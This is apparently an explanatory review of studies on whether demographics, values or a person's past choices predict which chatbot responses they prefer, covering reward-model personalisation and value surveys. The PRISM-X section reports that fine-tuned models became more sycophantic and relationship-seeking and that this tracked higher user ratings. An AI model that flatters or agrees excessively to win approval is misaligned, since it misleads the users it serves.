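Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US, sampled in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner or called a tie, and did the same for four qualities.

Preferences differed most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. The 22 groups made similar numbers of comparisons, so noisier data for age is unlikely to explain the result.

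But a large shift in rank can come from a small difference in preferences. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to tell apart, and a small change in strength can move a chatbot past several others. In the HUMAINE formula, an advantage of 0.1 corresponds to winning 55% of the votes that aren't ties. If younger people favoured A by 0.1 and older people favoured B by 0.1, the two chatbots would swap places between the age groups, but age would predict individual choices no better than in the 55–45 example.

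One might expect politics to matter more than age if values caused most disagreement, but the small political differences here tell us little about how people would react to contrasting answers on abortion. Most of the conversations (71.5%) were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. Participants also called a tie 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may be similar in this respect, or that ordinary conversations rarely bring out the differences.

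Age doesn't seem to matter for every task. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares language models on marketing ideas, people in each age band from 25 to 64 ranked the models similarly. Rankings differed more only among participants under 25 and over 64, but each of these groups made fewer than 200 evaluations, so the differences may be due to chance.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that individual raters agreed poorly about how persuasive particular arguments were, but political, age and gender groups ranked the models in nearly the same order. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement with the overall ranking was 0.98 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.93 for people aged 61 to 70. These figures are slightly inflated because the overall ranking includes each group's own ratings. Even so, people can disagree a great deal without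 dividing along demographic lines.

### Traits or past choices?

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to use demographics if it had enough examples. The team combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts, for example on how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was, or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. The participants rated texts rather than choosing between AI responses, but the team's model used the same kind of architecture as a reward model, and judgements of offensiveness plausibly involve values.

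Researchers trained versions of Llama 3 on the text alone, on the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and on the text with an arbitrary ID number. The ID number contains no information about the person, but it lets the model learn how each annotator tends to rate things.

On new texts rated by familiar annotators, the traits improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID made hardly any difference. Neither helped appreciably with annotators the model had never seen. This was inevitable for the ID numbers, because the model had no earlier ratings linked to them. For the traits, it means the model had learned almost nothing from, say, some older people's judgments of politeness that helped it predict those of other older people.

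The traits had helped with familiar annotators mainly because some combinations of traits were unique. One dataset had a single Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school, so his traits identified him as well as an ID number would. It also had 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees, whom the traits couldn't tell apart. The traits helped most for annotators with unique profiles and didn't help consistently for those with common ones.

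Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The test on new annotators can't rule this out, because the model had few similar people to learn from. They cite earlier work in which traits predicted ratings better than IDs, and research suggesting that traits matter most when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. An average over thousands of unrelated texts could hide such effects.

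In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared how well demographics and past choices predict users' preferences on PRISM. Their method, SynthesizeMe, asks a language model to guess why a user made each of their earlier choices, and keeps the guesses that led to correct predictions. The model then writes a short description of the user and selects some past choices as examples. When it predicts a new choice, its prompt can include the description, the examples or both.

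| Information available | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics added | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Best SynthesizeMe prompt added | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Pooled reward model trained on PRISM, no personal information | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

The figures are accuracy on held-out data, where guessing would give 50%. They are low partly because the team kept only pairs on which several language-model judges disagreed. The margin of error for the first three rows is about ±1.2 points.

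Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics. Past choices did better by 3.9 points with the largest model, but demographics did better with the smallest. The comparison also favours SynthesizeMe, because the table shows the best of several versions. With the largest model, the written description alone scored 53.8%, about the same as demographics, while the examples alone scored 57.8%, so the advantage came from seeing what the person had chosen. Unlike demographics, past choices also accumulate as a person uses a chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice.

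The pooled reward model beat all of these prompts without any information about the user. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience with AI to a pooled model of PRISM, accuracy fell by 0.55 points.

### Can a reward model learn a country's preferences?

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained a separate reward model for PRISM participants from each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a general reward model trained on other people's preferences. Their method, SCPO, discards pairs on which the general model already strongly agrees with the participant, since these teach it little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

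weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the general model's scores for the responses that the participant chose and rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. A pair has full weight if the general model scores the chosen response higher, and less weight the further the chosen response scores below the rejected one. With β at 1, a South African's choice between two poems about family has a weight of 0.75, because the general model scored the other poem only slightly higher. Another South African compared answers on whether rich people control the government, and preferred the one that called the topic complex. That choice has a weight of 0.25.

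| Average held-out accuracy, seven countries | Starting from OpenAssistant | Starting from Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of SCPO | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The gain over the general model is 4.9 points with OpenAssistant, an older and smaller model, but only 0.5 with Tülu 3. Even the larger gain may have little to do with country, because the general models weren't trained on PRISM and the country models could have improved by learning what PRISM participants in all countries like. To isolate the effect of country, the researchers would have needed to compare the country models with one trained on PRISM participants from all countries, or test whether the Chilean model predicts Chileans' preferences better than Canadians'.

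The test sets also contain few people. The team required only that a country have more than 20 participants and set aside 15% of them for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have six test users. Accuracy for Mexico rose from 52% to 68% in one version with OpenAssistant but never exceeded 54% with Tülu 3. That gap would be odd if Mexicans had a distinctive taste that any good reward model could learn.

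In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the filtered pairs without weighting them. It correctly predicted 63% of the test choices on which participants disagreed with the general model, but only 47% of all choices. This implies that it got only about 35% right where participants agreed with the general model. It may have learned to choose whatever the general model would reject, which would score well on the disagreements in any country.

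Oh and colleagues then tested SCPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. They scored every answer with the reward model and compared the pattern of scores with the country's actual answers. Average similarity across four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. It reached about 92 for Chile, Mexico and Canada but fell slightly for Australia, from 82.1 to 81.8. The team left out South Africa, which has no survey data, and two countries where SCPO hadn't beaten ordinary training on PRISM. The improvement is larger than on PRISM, but there is again no check that each model fits its own country best.

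It is also unclear how much the models learned about values. Oh and colleagues report that the pairs their method emphasised often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation. The weighting probably contributes to this, because it treats strong disagreement with the general model as more likely to be bias or error. If a country's participants firmly rejected a moral position that the general model favoured, SCPO would give those choices the least weight.

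### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

A reward model given no demographic information may still match some groups' opinions better than others'. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with seven open reward models and 493 questions from US opinion surveys. For example, if a reward model gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0, the logistic formula turns these scores into 73% and 27%. If 60% of a group answered "yes", the model is 13 percentage points away and its alignment with the group is 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

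How closely a reward model matched a group's opinions depended mostly on the model. In a similar test on PRISM, the models' alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and the worst were with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

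This doesn't necessarily mean the models favour Southerners' opinions. A model that scores "yes" and "no" equally has an alignment of 0.95 with a group split 55–45, but only 0.60 with a group split 90–10. People at the political extremes probably agree with one another more than moderates do, so such a model would match them badly. The survey also measured people's opinions, not which chatbot responses they prefer.

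Yang then tried to shift the scores towards particular groups by adding demographic prompts. One described the person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave a survey question about the trait with its answer. The effects were statistically significant but tiny, with effect sizes from 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. The tests mostly date from 2024, and reward models may never have seen examples in which a description of the user changed which response was better. The prompts may therefore have failed because of the models' training as well as because demographics predict preferences only weakly.

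### Why demographics can't settle whether values matter

Demographics can predict choices poorly even when values determine every choice. Suppose people compare two responses about assisted dying, and each person chooses the one that matches their own view. If 60% of people under 40 support it and 40% of older people do, age predicts 60% of choices correctly and explains 4% of the variance. A developer could predict every choice by asking people for their view. Similarly, a developer can learn more about whether someone likes short answers by asking them than by looking up their age.

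*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) provides some evidence that descriptions of people's values are more informative about raters than demographics are. A language model wrote a profile of each person's values from their past ratings. The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings, and grouping people by profile explained more than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits. However, a profile based on someone's ratings may capture their tastes as well as their values.

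Groups can also differ in which responses they prefer because they ask about different topics, even if their members have identical values and tastes. Suppose people of all ages prefer the longer answer 70% of the time on health questions and 40% on recipes. If health makes up 70% of older people's questions and 30% of younger people's, with recipes making up the rest, older people will choose the longer answer 61% of the time and younger people 49%. HUMAINE participants chose their own topics, so this could explain some of the differences between age groups.

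Showing both groups the same responses to the same prompts would remove this problem. But if older people still preferred different responses, the reason might be their eyesight, their experience with chatbots or the style of writing they grew up with, rather than their values.

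## Can a model learn one person's preferences, and what does it learn?

If a person's age or country is a poor predictor of which response they prefer, a developer can try to learn from the person's own choices instead, but each person makes few of them. A reward model may represent a response with thousands of numbers and learn a weight for each, while a typical PRISM participant's record contains only about eight comparisons. Personal reward models therefore rely mostly on other people's choices.

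### A few shared scores, weighted differently

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrowed an idea from recommender systems, which suggest films by finding patterns across many viewers' ratings. Their method, also called LoRe, gives each response several scores instead of one. All users share these scores, but each user weights them differently:

reward for person i = sum over scores k of w_ik × R_k(prompt, response)

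Here R_k is a shared score, and w_ik is person i's weight on it. Each person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose one score rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. (Real LoRe scores have no labels.) A long response gets 4 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short one gets 1 and 2. For someone with weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity, the long response is worth 3.2 and the short one 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that they choose the long one. For someone with the weights reversed, the values are 0.8 and 1.8, and the chance that they choose the long one is 27%.

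LoRe uses a pretrained reward model, without changing it, to convert each response into 4,096 numbers (an embedding). It then learns the shared scores and the training users' weights together, by finding the values that make those users' choices most probable. For a new user, it keeps the shared scores fixed and learns only the weights. With five shared scores, it estimates four numbers for each new user, since the fifth weight follows from the others.

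The published results looked impressive:

| Published held-out accuracy | Pretrained reward model | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, training users | 58.8% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM, new users | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, training users | 56.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, new users | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Simulated users, training | 78.4% | 86.3% | 94.3% |
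| Simulated users, new | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The results on simulated users show that LoRe works when its assumptions hold, since those users' preferences were mixtures of ten existing reward models, the kind of structure LoRe is designed to find. The PRISM result is more surprising. About four comparisons from each new user apparently raised accuracy by 10 points over the pooled model, even though personal weights estimated from so few conversations should be mostly noise.

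Eldagla and colleagues found a bug that helps explain it. LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. When they corrected the formatting, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model's. They cite private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicating that the bug affected the published accuracies. It isn't clear by how much, since the published figure for PRISM was 71%, not 98%. It also isn't clear whether the Reddit results had the same problem.

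### Removing the personal part

LoRe uses a single set of weights for both what a person shares with everyone else and what is particular to them. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method from Eldagla and colleagues, separates the two into the population and per-user terms described earlier. It penalises large per-user terms, which keeps the estimates for people with few recorded choices close to those for the population.

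Reward Basis Decomposition also allows negative weights, unlike LoRe. If the only shared score rewards lists, LoRe must give everyone a weight of 1 on it, so it can't represent someone who dislikes lists. Reward Basis Decomposition can give that person a weight of −1. On synthetic data with a single shared score, it predicted 89.0% of held-out choices, while LoRe was close to chance at 50.9%.

The team compared the methods on 200 annotators from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 usable comparisons in English (median 225). LoRe largely memorised the training data. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, worse than the pretrained reward model's 64%. Reward Basis Decomposition fitted 72.5% of the training choices and predicted 67% of the held-out ones.

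All of that improvement came from the population term. Removing every per-user term lowered held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points (with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs), or about six of the 9,010 test pairs.

An overly strong penalty could have hidden a gain from personal weights, but removing the penalty didn't reveal one, and neither did restricting the analysis to the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons. The team also learned personal weights for 60 people whose choices the model had not been trained on. The population term alone predicted 66.6% of their choices. Adding personal weights lowered this to 65.4% when the weights were learned from five comparisons, and to 66.1% when they were learned from 50.

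On PRISM, weights fitted to some of a participant's choices predicted that person's other choices no better than weights fitted to a randomly chosen participant's choices. On Community Alignment, with 941 annotators split into two halves, weights fitted to the first half predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own weights did (67.0% compared with 67.2%).

### What the missing gain rules out

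A method might find no personal preferences because it is bad at detecting them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 synthetic users with known likes and dislikes, and had them all judge the same pool of responses. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the response pairs. In one run, a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices correctly, while personal weights predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting that user's choices than another user's weights were.

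However, synthetic users are much easier to predict than people. These synthetic users never chose by mistake, and the team left out pairs of responses that a user valued almost equally.

A second check used real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers split participants into two groups and assigned them opposite preferences, so that one group liked whatever the other disliked. With about 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So a participant's record is long enough to reveal some personal preferences.

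But the planted preference was very strong, at half the size of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would contain only about 1/64 of their size (1/√4096), so the planted signal would be about 32 times larger than normal variation in that direction. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, the check provides little evidence about whether the method would find a mild preference.

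The result is therefore good evidence against strong, steady and opposing preferences on features that the embeddings represent clearly. It doesn't rule out preferences that are too weak to detect or that depend on the situation. For example, someone may want lists for travel plans and paragraphs for advice, so no single weight on lists would describe their preferences. People may also differ in how strongly they prefer a response, even when they choose the same one.

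The embeddings may also be poorly suited to learning preferences based on values. They come from a reward model built to predict what people generally like, so they may capture the writing quality of an answer on abortion better than the side it takes. The planted preferences couldn't reveal this weakness, because the researchers defined them using the same embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the method can recover with these embeddings and data.

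### Learning features that people can read

The scores have no labels, so the per-user terms wouldn't have shown what people disagreed about even if they had improved accuracy. Movva and colleagues designed a method that produces features with descriptions. They applied it to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a collection of Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 preference mixture. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might decide most of those choices.

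A text-embedding model converts the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers, and subtracting one list from the other records how the responses differ. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to capture one recognisable contrast.

Second, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another language model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't fit. Third, a regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

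The researchers measured predictions with AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that the model gives response A a higher predicted chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that A lost. Predictions from the readable features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, so the features miss some of what drives people's choices. But they seem to capture reasons that people recognise. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

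Movva and colleagues call a feature subjective if its weight varies between annotators. These were the five most subjective in Community Alignment:

| Feature of a response | Average weight | Spread across annotators | Share who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
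| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

The 18% is the paper's estimate, and the other shares follow from the averages and spreads if the weights are normally distributed. Most people lean the same way on each of the five features and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Food, outdoor activities and economic framing were among the least subjective features, with spreads of 0.07 or 0.08.

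The team then tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They fitted a pooled model to annotators who had made few comparisons. For each of the more active annotators, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs versus lists, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. They tested the result on the person's remaining conversations, and AUC rose by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available to learn from, picking those in which the format differed most worked better than picking at random.

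### Why do the two papers disagree?

Both papers use Community Alignment, but one finds a small gain from personal weights and the other finds none. This may be partly because they measure success differently. Accuracy depends only on whether a model picks the preferred response, while AUC also changes with the model's confidence.

For example, suppose a pooled model gives response A a 70% chance of winning in one pair, where A is a list, and a 65% chance in another, where A is more relevant. An annotator who doesn't particularly like lists chooses A only in the second pair. Lowering this person's weight on lists might reduce A's chance in the first pair to 60%. The model still predicts A in both pairs, so its accuracy stays at 50%. But AUC improves, because the model now gives A a higher chance in the pair A won than in the pair it lost.

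The two methods also learn different things. Movva and colleagues adjusted one feature already known to be divisive, and let it vary by about as much as annotators differ. Reward Basis Decomposition had to find useful directions and applied the same penalty to all of them. Weakening that penalty to preserve a real preference about lists also lets in noise from the other directions. This could explain why changing the penalty didn't help.

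Some of the gain that Movva and colleagues report may not be personal. They fitted the pooled model to less active annotators and tested it on more active ones. If the active annotators felt differently about lists than the less active ones, their individual weights would all move in the same direction and predictions would improve. A pooled model fitted to the active group would gain just as much. Reward Basis Decomposition avoids this problem because its population and per-user terms come from the same people.

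Even if annotators really disagree about lists, accounting for this would probably have a small effect on accuracy. Suppose that one pair in five contrasts a list with paragraphs and 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. If personal weights raised accuracy from 40% to 60% for those annotators on those pairs, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.7 percentage points (0.2 × 0.18 × 20). The gain would be smaller still if annotators often chose based on other features, or if the weights were imprecise. Fitting both kinds of model to the same annotators, and reporting both accuracy and AUC, would show how much the papers' results really conflict.

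### Do personal weights capture style or values?

The 1.1% gain is evidence about style, because the team deliberately personalised only format. They considered this low-risk, whereas adapting to users' politics could create echo chambers. The experiment therefore didn't test whether personal weights on value-laden features would improve predictions.

Even a preference for lists may reflect context. One Community Alignment annotator chose a bicycle itinerary because the list made the route easier to understand. Someone who mostly asks for itineraries would seem to have a lasting preference for lists.

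Three of the five most subjective features concern content, and values might affect all three, but we can't tell from a feature's label alone whether they do. Emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that people disliked these responses mainly because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. An annotator who minded these responses less might care more about the environment, or might have asked questions where sustainability was relevant.

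Some evidence suggests that values play a role. Annotators' politics predicted their weights on sustainability and on cultural or spiritual reflections, and their country predicted how they responded to advice favouring traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. Weights on paragraphs varied with age, education and gender instead. These differences were statistically significant, but the tests don't show their size.

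Eldagla and colleagues compared their population term with eleven named concepts. It matched confidence, helpfulness and fluency most clearly, and had no detectable match with "values". However, their measure of values was almost identical to their measure of safety (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). The measures also depended on which language model had written the example texts, and for repetition two models produced nearly unrelated or even opposing directions (−0.25). The missing match is therefore very weak evidence that the population term doesn't reflect values. They didn't interpret the per-user terms for real people, which were too similar to the population term to show anything specific to each person.

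### Did people prefer models trained on their own choices?

All the results so far come from testing whether a model can predict choices people have already made. *PRISM-X* instead tested whether people preferred the responses of a model personalised for them. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

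The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training. The pooled model was this model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences. The personalised model also learned from everyone's preferences, but it added ten learned vectors for each participant in front of their prompt. Each participant's vectors were a personal mixture of shared components, much like the weights in LoRe. The prompted model had no extra training and received a written description of the participant.

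Each participant had four rounds of conversation, one for each of the original study's three types and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening prompt and chose their favourite of four models' responses. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen first | Odds of first choice, relative to base | Rating, relative to base |
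|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but most of the benefit didn't depend on knowing the individual. Compared with the base model, the pooled model achieved about two-thirds of the personalised model's gain in first choices and three-quarters of its gain in ratings. The personalised model was rated 1.46 points higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant difference. The difference in first choices fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054), and there was no detectable difference in how often people ranked each model first after the full conversations.

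The pooled model may already adapt to people indirectly. If people who ask about emotional problems tend to like warm responses, the model can learn to answer those questions warmly without knowing who is asking. *PRISM-X* suggests this as one reason for the small gap.

It is also uncertain whether the 1.46 points came from learning about individuals, because no participant tried a model with another person's vectors. The extra vectors and the different training method might have improved the responses for everybody, in which case a stranger's vectors would have worked just as well. Comparing a person's own vectors with another person's, as Eldagla and colleagues did with weights, would have tested this directly.

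If the personalised model had learned people's values, we might expect it to have a larger advantage in conversations about values or controversial subjects. The researchers found no significant difference in the models' preference results between types of conversation, but the personal advantage was so small that the study may not have been able to detect a difference.

### Length, specificity and sycophancy

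Participants chose longer responses more often. For every additional 100 characters in the opening response, the odds of it being chosen were 1.57 times as high. The fine-tuned models wrote about 355 characters on average, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model.

A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage over the base model and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage. The pooled model's responses were 49 characters longer than the base model's, which would multiply their odds of being chosen by 1.57^0.49 = 1.25. The actual figure was 1.31. The prompted model's responses were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which gives a predicted figure of 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80.

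The researchers' own analysis supports this. After they adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, and the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be chosen. The personalised model still had a significant advantage over the base model. Length is also unlikely to explain the gap between the personalised and pooled models, because their responses were about equally long.

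The researchers had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits:

| Trait | Effect of fine-tuning on the score | Change in rating per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness (taking a clear position) | −0.11 | none detected |

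The changes in rating are adjusted for length and the other traits. Multiplying the two columns suggests that greater specificity was associated with about 2.2 extra rating points for the fine-tuned models, sycophancy with 1.1 and relationship-seeking with 0.7. The first two figures are similar in size to the whole benefit of personalisation. But these are correlations, and people may have steered the models they liked into more specific or friendlier conversations.

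The association with sycophancy makes it harder to judge whether a chatbot has learned someone's values. A response that agrees with the user may seem to reflect their convictions even if the chatbot would agree just as readily with someone who held the opposite view, and a high rating wouldn't rule that out.

The result for opinionatedness is an average, so the preferences of people who liked a chatbot to take a position may have cancelled out those of people who disliked it. The score also measures how firmly a response takes a position, not which one, so it misses disagreement between people on opposite sides of an issue.

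### Describing the user in a prompt

Although the prompted model did poorly, chatbots may still benefit from what users say about themselves. The researchers tested two kinds of description. One contained only demographics and took about 175 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other added a summary, written by GPT-4o, of the participant's stated wishes, conversations and past choices, and took about 581 tokens. Models given only demographics had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those also given the summary and 65 for the personalised model.

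This fits the evidence that past choices are more informative to a model than demographics, although different participants received the two kinds of description. Both versions used fairly small open models, Llama 8B or 70B, and the team hadn't optimised the prompts. *PRISM-X* acknowledges that prompting probably works better with frontier models. A developer could also ask the prompted model for longer responses, which might remove much of its disadvantage without teaching it anything about the user.

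### Do people still want the same things?

Personalisation based on old data makes sense only if people still want similar things. When shown the descriptions of their ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. When they could edit the text, 47% did, and most of the changes were small. Their preferences stayed similar even though the share of these participants who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

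That suggests considerable stability, but agreeing with your own earlier words is easier than writing the same thing again without seeing them. Many people would also endorse a general wish for honest and accurate answers at any time, whether or not it affects which responses they choose. In a stricter test, participants would write new descriptions before seeing the old ones, and would also compare some of the same responses again.

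The one detectable change in participants' wishes was that the share asking for personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%. Participants preferred chatbots to learn through ratings and stated preferences. They gave these active methods an average of 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for passive methods, such as inferring preferences from chat history or psychological traits.

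## Do people choose differently when responses express different values?

A study can detect disagreement about values only if people can choose between responses that express different values. In most of the datasets so far, whether they could depended on how the chatbots ordinarily responded. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had a model write responses with opposing values and showed them to 15,000 people in five countries. They then built Community Alignment, the dataset that other researchers later used to train per-user models.

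### Two dimensions of values

In the paper's example, someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers comfort through religion ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), and the other says that healing takes time. An atheist might find the first reply presumptuous, while a devout person might find the second cold.

These replies differ on the first of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the long-running international World Values Survey. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. The first dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride) to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are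 associated with low trust of outsiders, to self-expression values, such as environmental protection, gender equality and having a say in decisions. A churchgoer who campaigns for the environment might be traditional on the first dimension and near the self-expression end of the second.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues chose the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions after a smaller study with about 200 people per country. Participants in that study wrote some responses of their own and judged others that varied on four dimensions: the two Inglehart-Welzel ones, views on gender roles, and individualism versus collectivism. Their preferences varied most on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, so the main survey used these for 70% of its prompts.

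### How the survey worked

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey had 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 prompts at random and picked one of four responses to each.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four responses. Two expressed values at opposite ends of a dimension, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the default, which the model wrote without any instruction about values. The researchers selected the first three by hand from a longer list.

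Choosing a traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A person's position on each dimension is their average score, excluding prompts where they picked the default.

In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number fell in each of the four quadrants (traditional and survival, traditional and self-expression, and so on). The countries looked much alike.

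The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge the values in their responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The researchers call the models' lack of variety an "algorithmic monoculture".

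### Would random choices look the same?

A few choices can make people look different even if they have no lasting preferences. Suppose someone picks at random among the three scored responses:

variance of one choice = (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.167

standard deviation of one choice = 0.41

standard deviation of an average of n choices = 0.41 / √n

Of each person's 20 prompts, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if the prompts were evenly split. Random choice would then spread people's scores with a standard deviation of 0.15. However, the analysis leaves out choices of the default response, which were common:

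| Country | Chose the default | Scored choices per dimension | Spread expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are estimates, which assume that people picked the default equally often on every kind of prompt.

If someone chose at random three times per dimension, close to the US figure, each dimension would have 27 equally likely sequences of scores. Seven of these average exactly 0.5, ten average less and ten average more. The person would fall in one of the four quadrants if neither dimension averaged exactly 0.5, which has a 55% chance (20/27 × 20/27), or about 14% for each quadrant.

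Random choice could also produce a figure close to the 41%. Since the models' scores were almost all in the top quadrant, their lowest scores were probably near 0.5. A random chooser would have a 40% chance (17/27 × 17/27) of scoring at least 0.5 on both dimensions. The 41% is therefore weak evidence that participants didn't choose at random, though it doesn't show that they did.

The random selection of prompts adds to the problem, because people who agree about every prompt can still get different scores if they see different prompts. Suppose everyone prefers the traditional response to a third of the prompts, the balanced one to another third and the secular one to the rest. If each person saw seven of the 21 prompts on a dimension, scores would still vary between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

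Zhang, Milli and colleagues don't compare their results with a random baseline or report how consistent each person's choices were. They could measure consistency by comparing two halves of each person's choices, as Chen and colleagues did for length. If people's values mattered, the correlation between the halves would still be low because each person made so few choices, but with 15,000 people it would be easy to distinguish from zero.

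People picked different responses. If 61% of Americans chose the default response on every prompt, two randomly chosen Americans would disagree at least 48% of the time. The survey doesn't show whether the same people keep choosing the traditional responses.

### What happens to the default response?

The researchers left the default out because it usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side, which would make a person who picked at random among all four responses seem to favour those values. When they put the default back in, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. Many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

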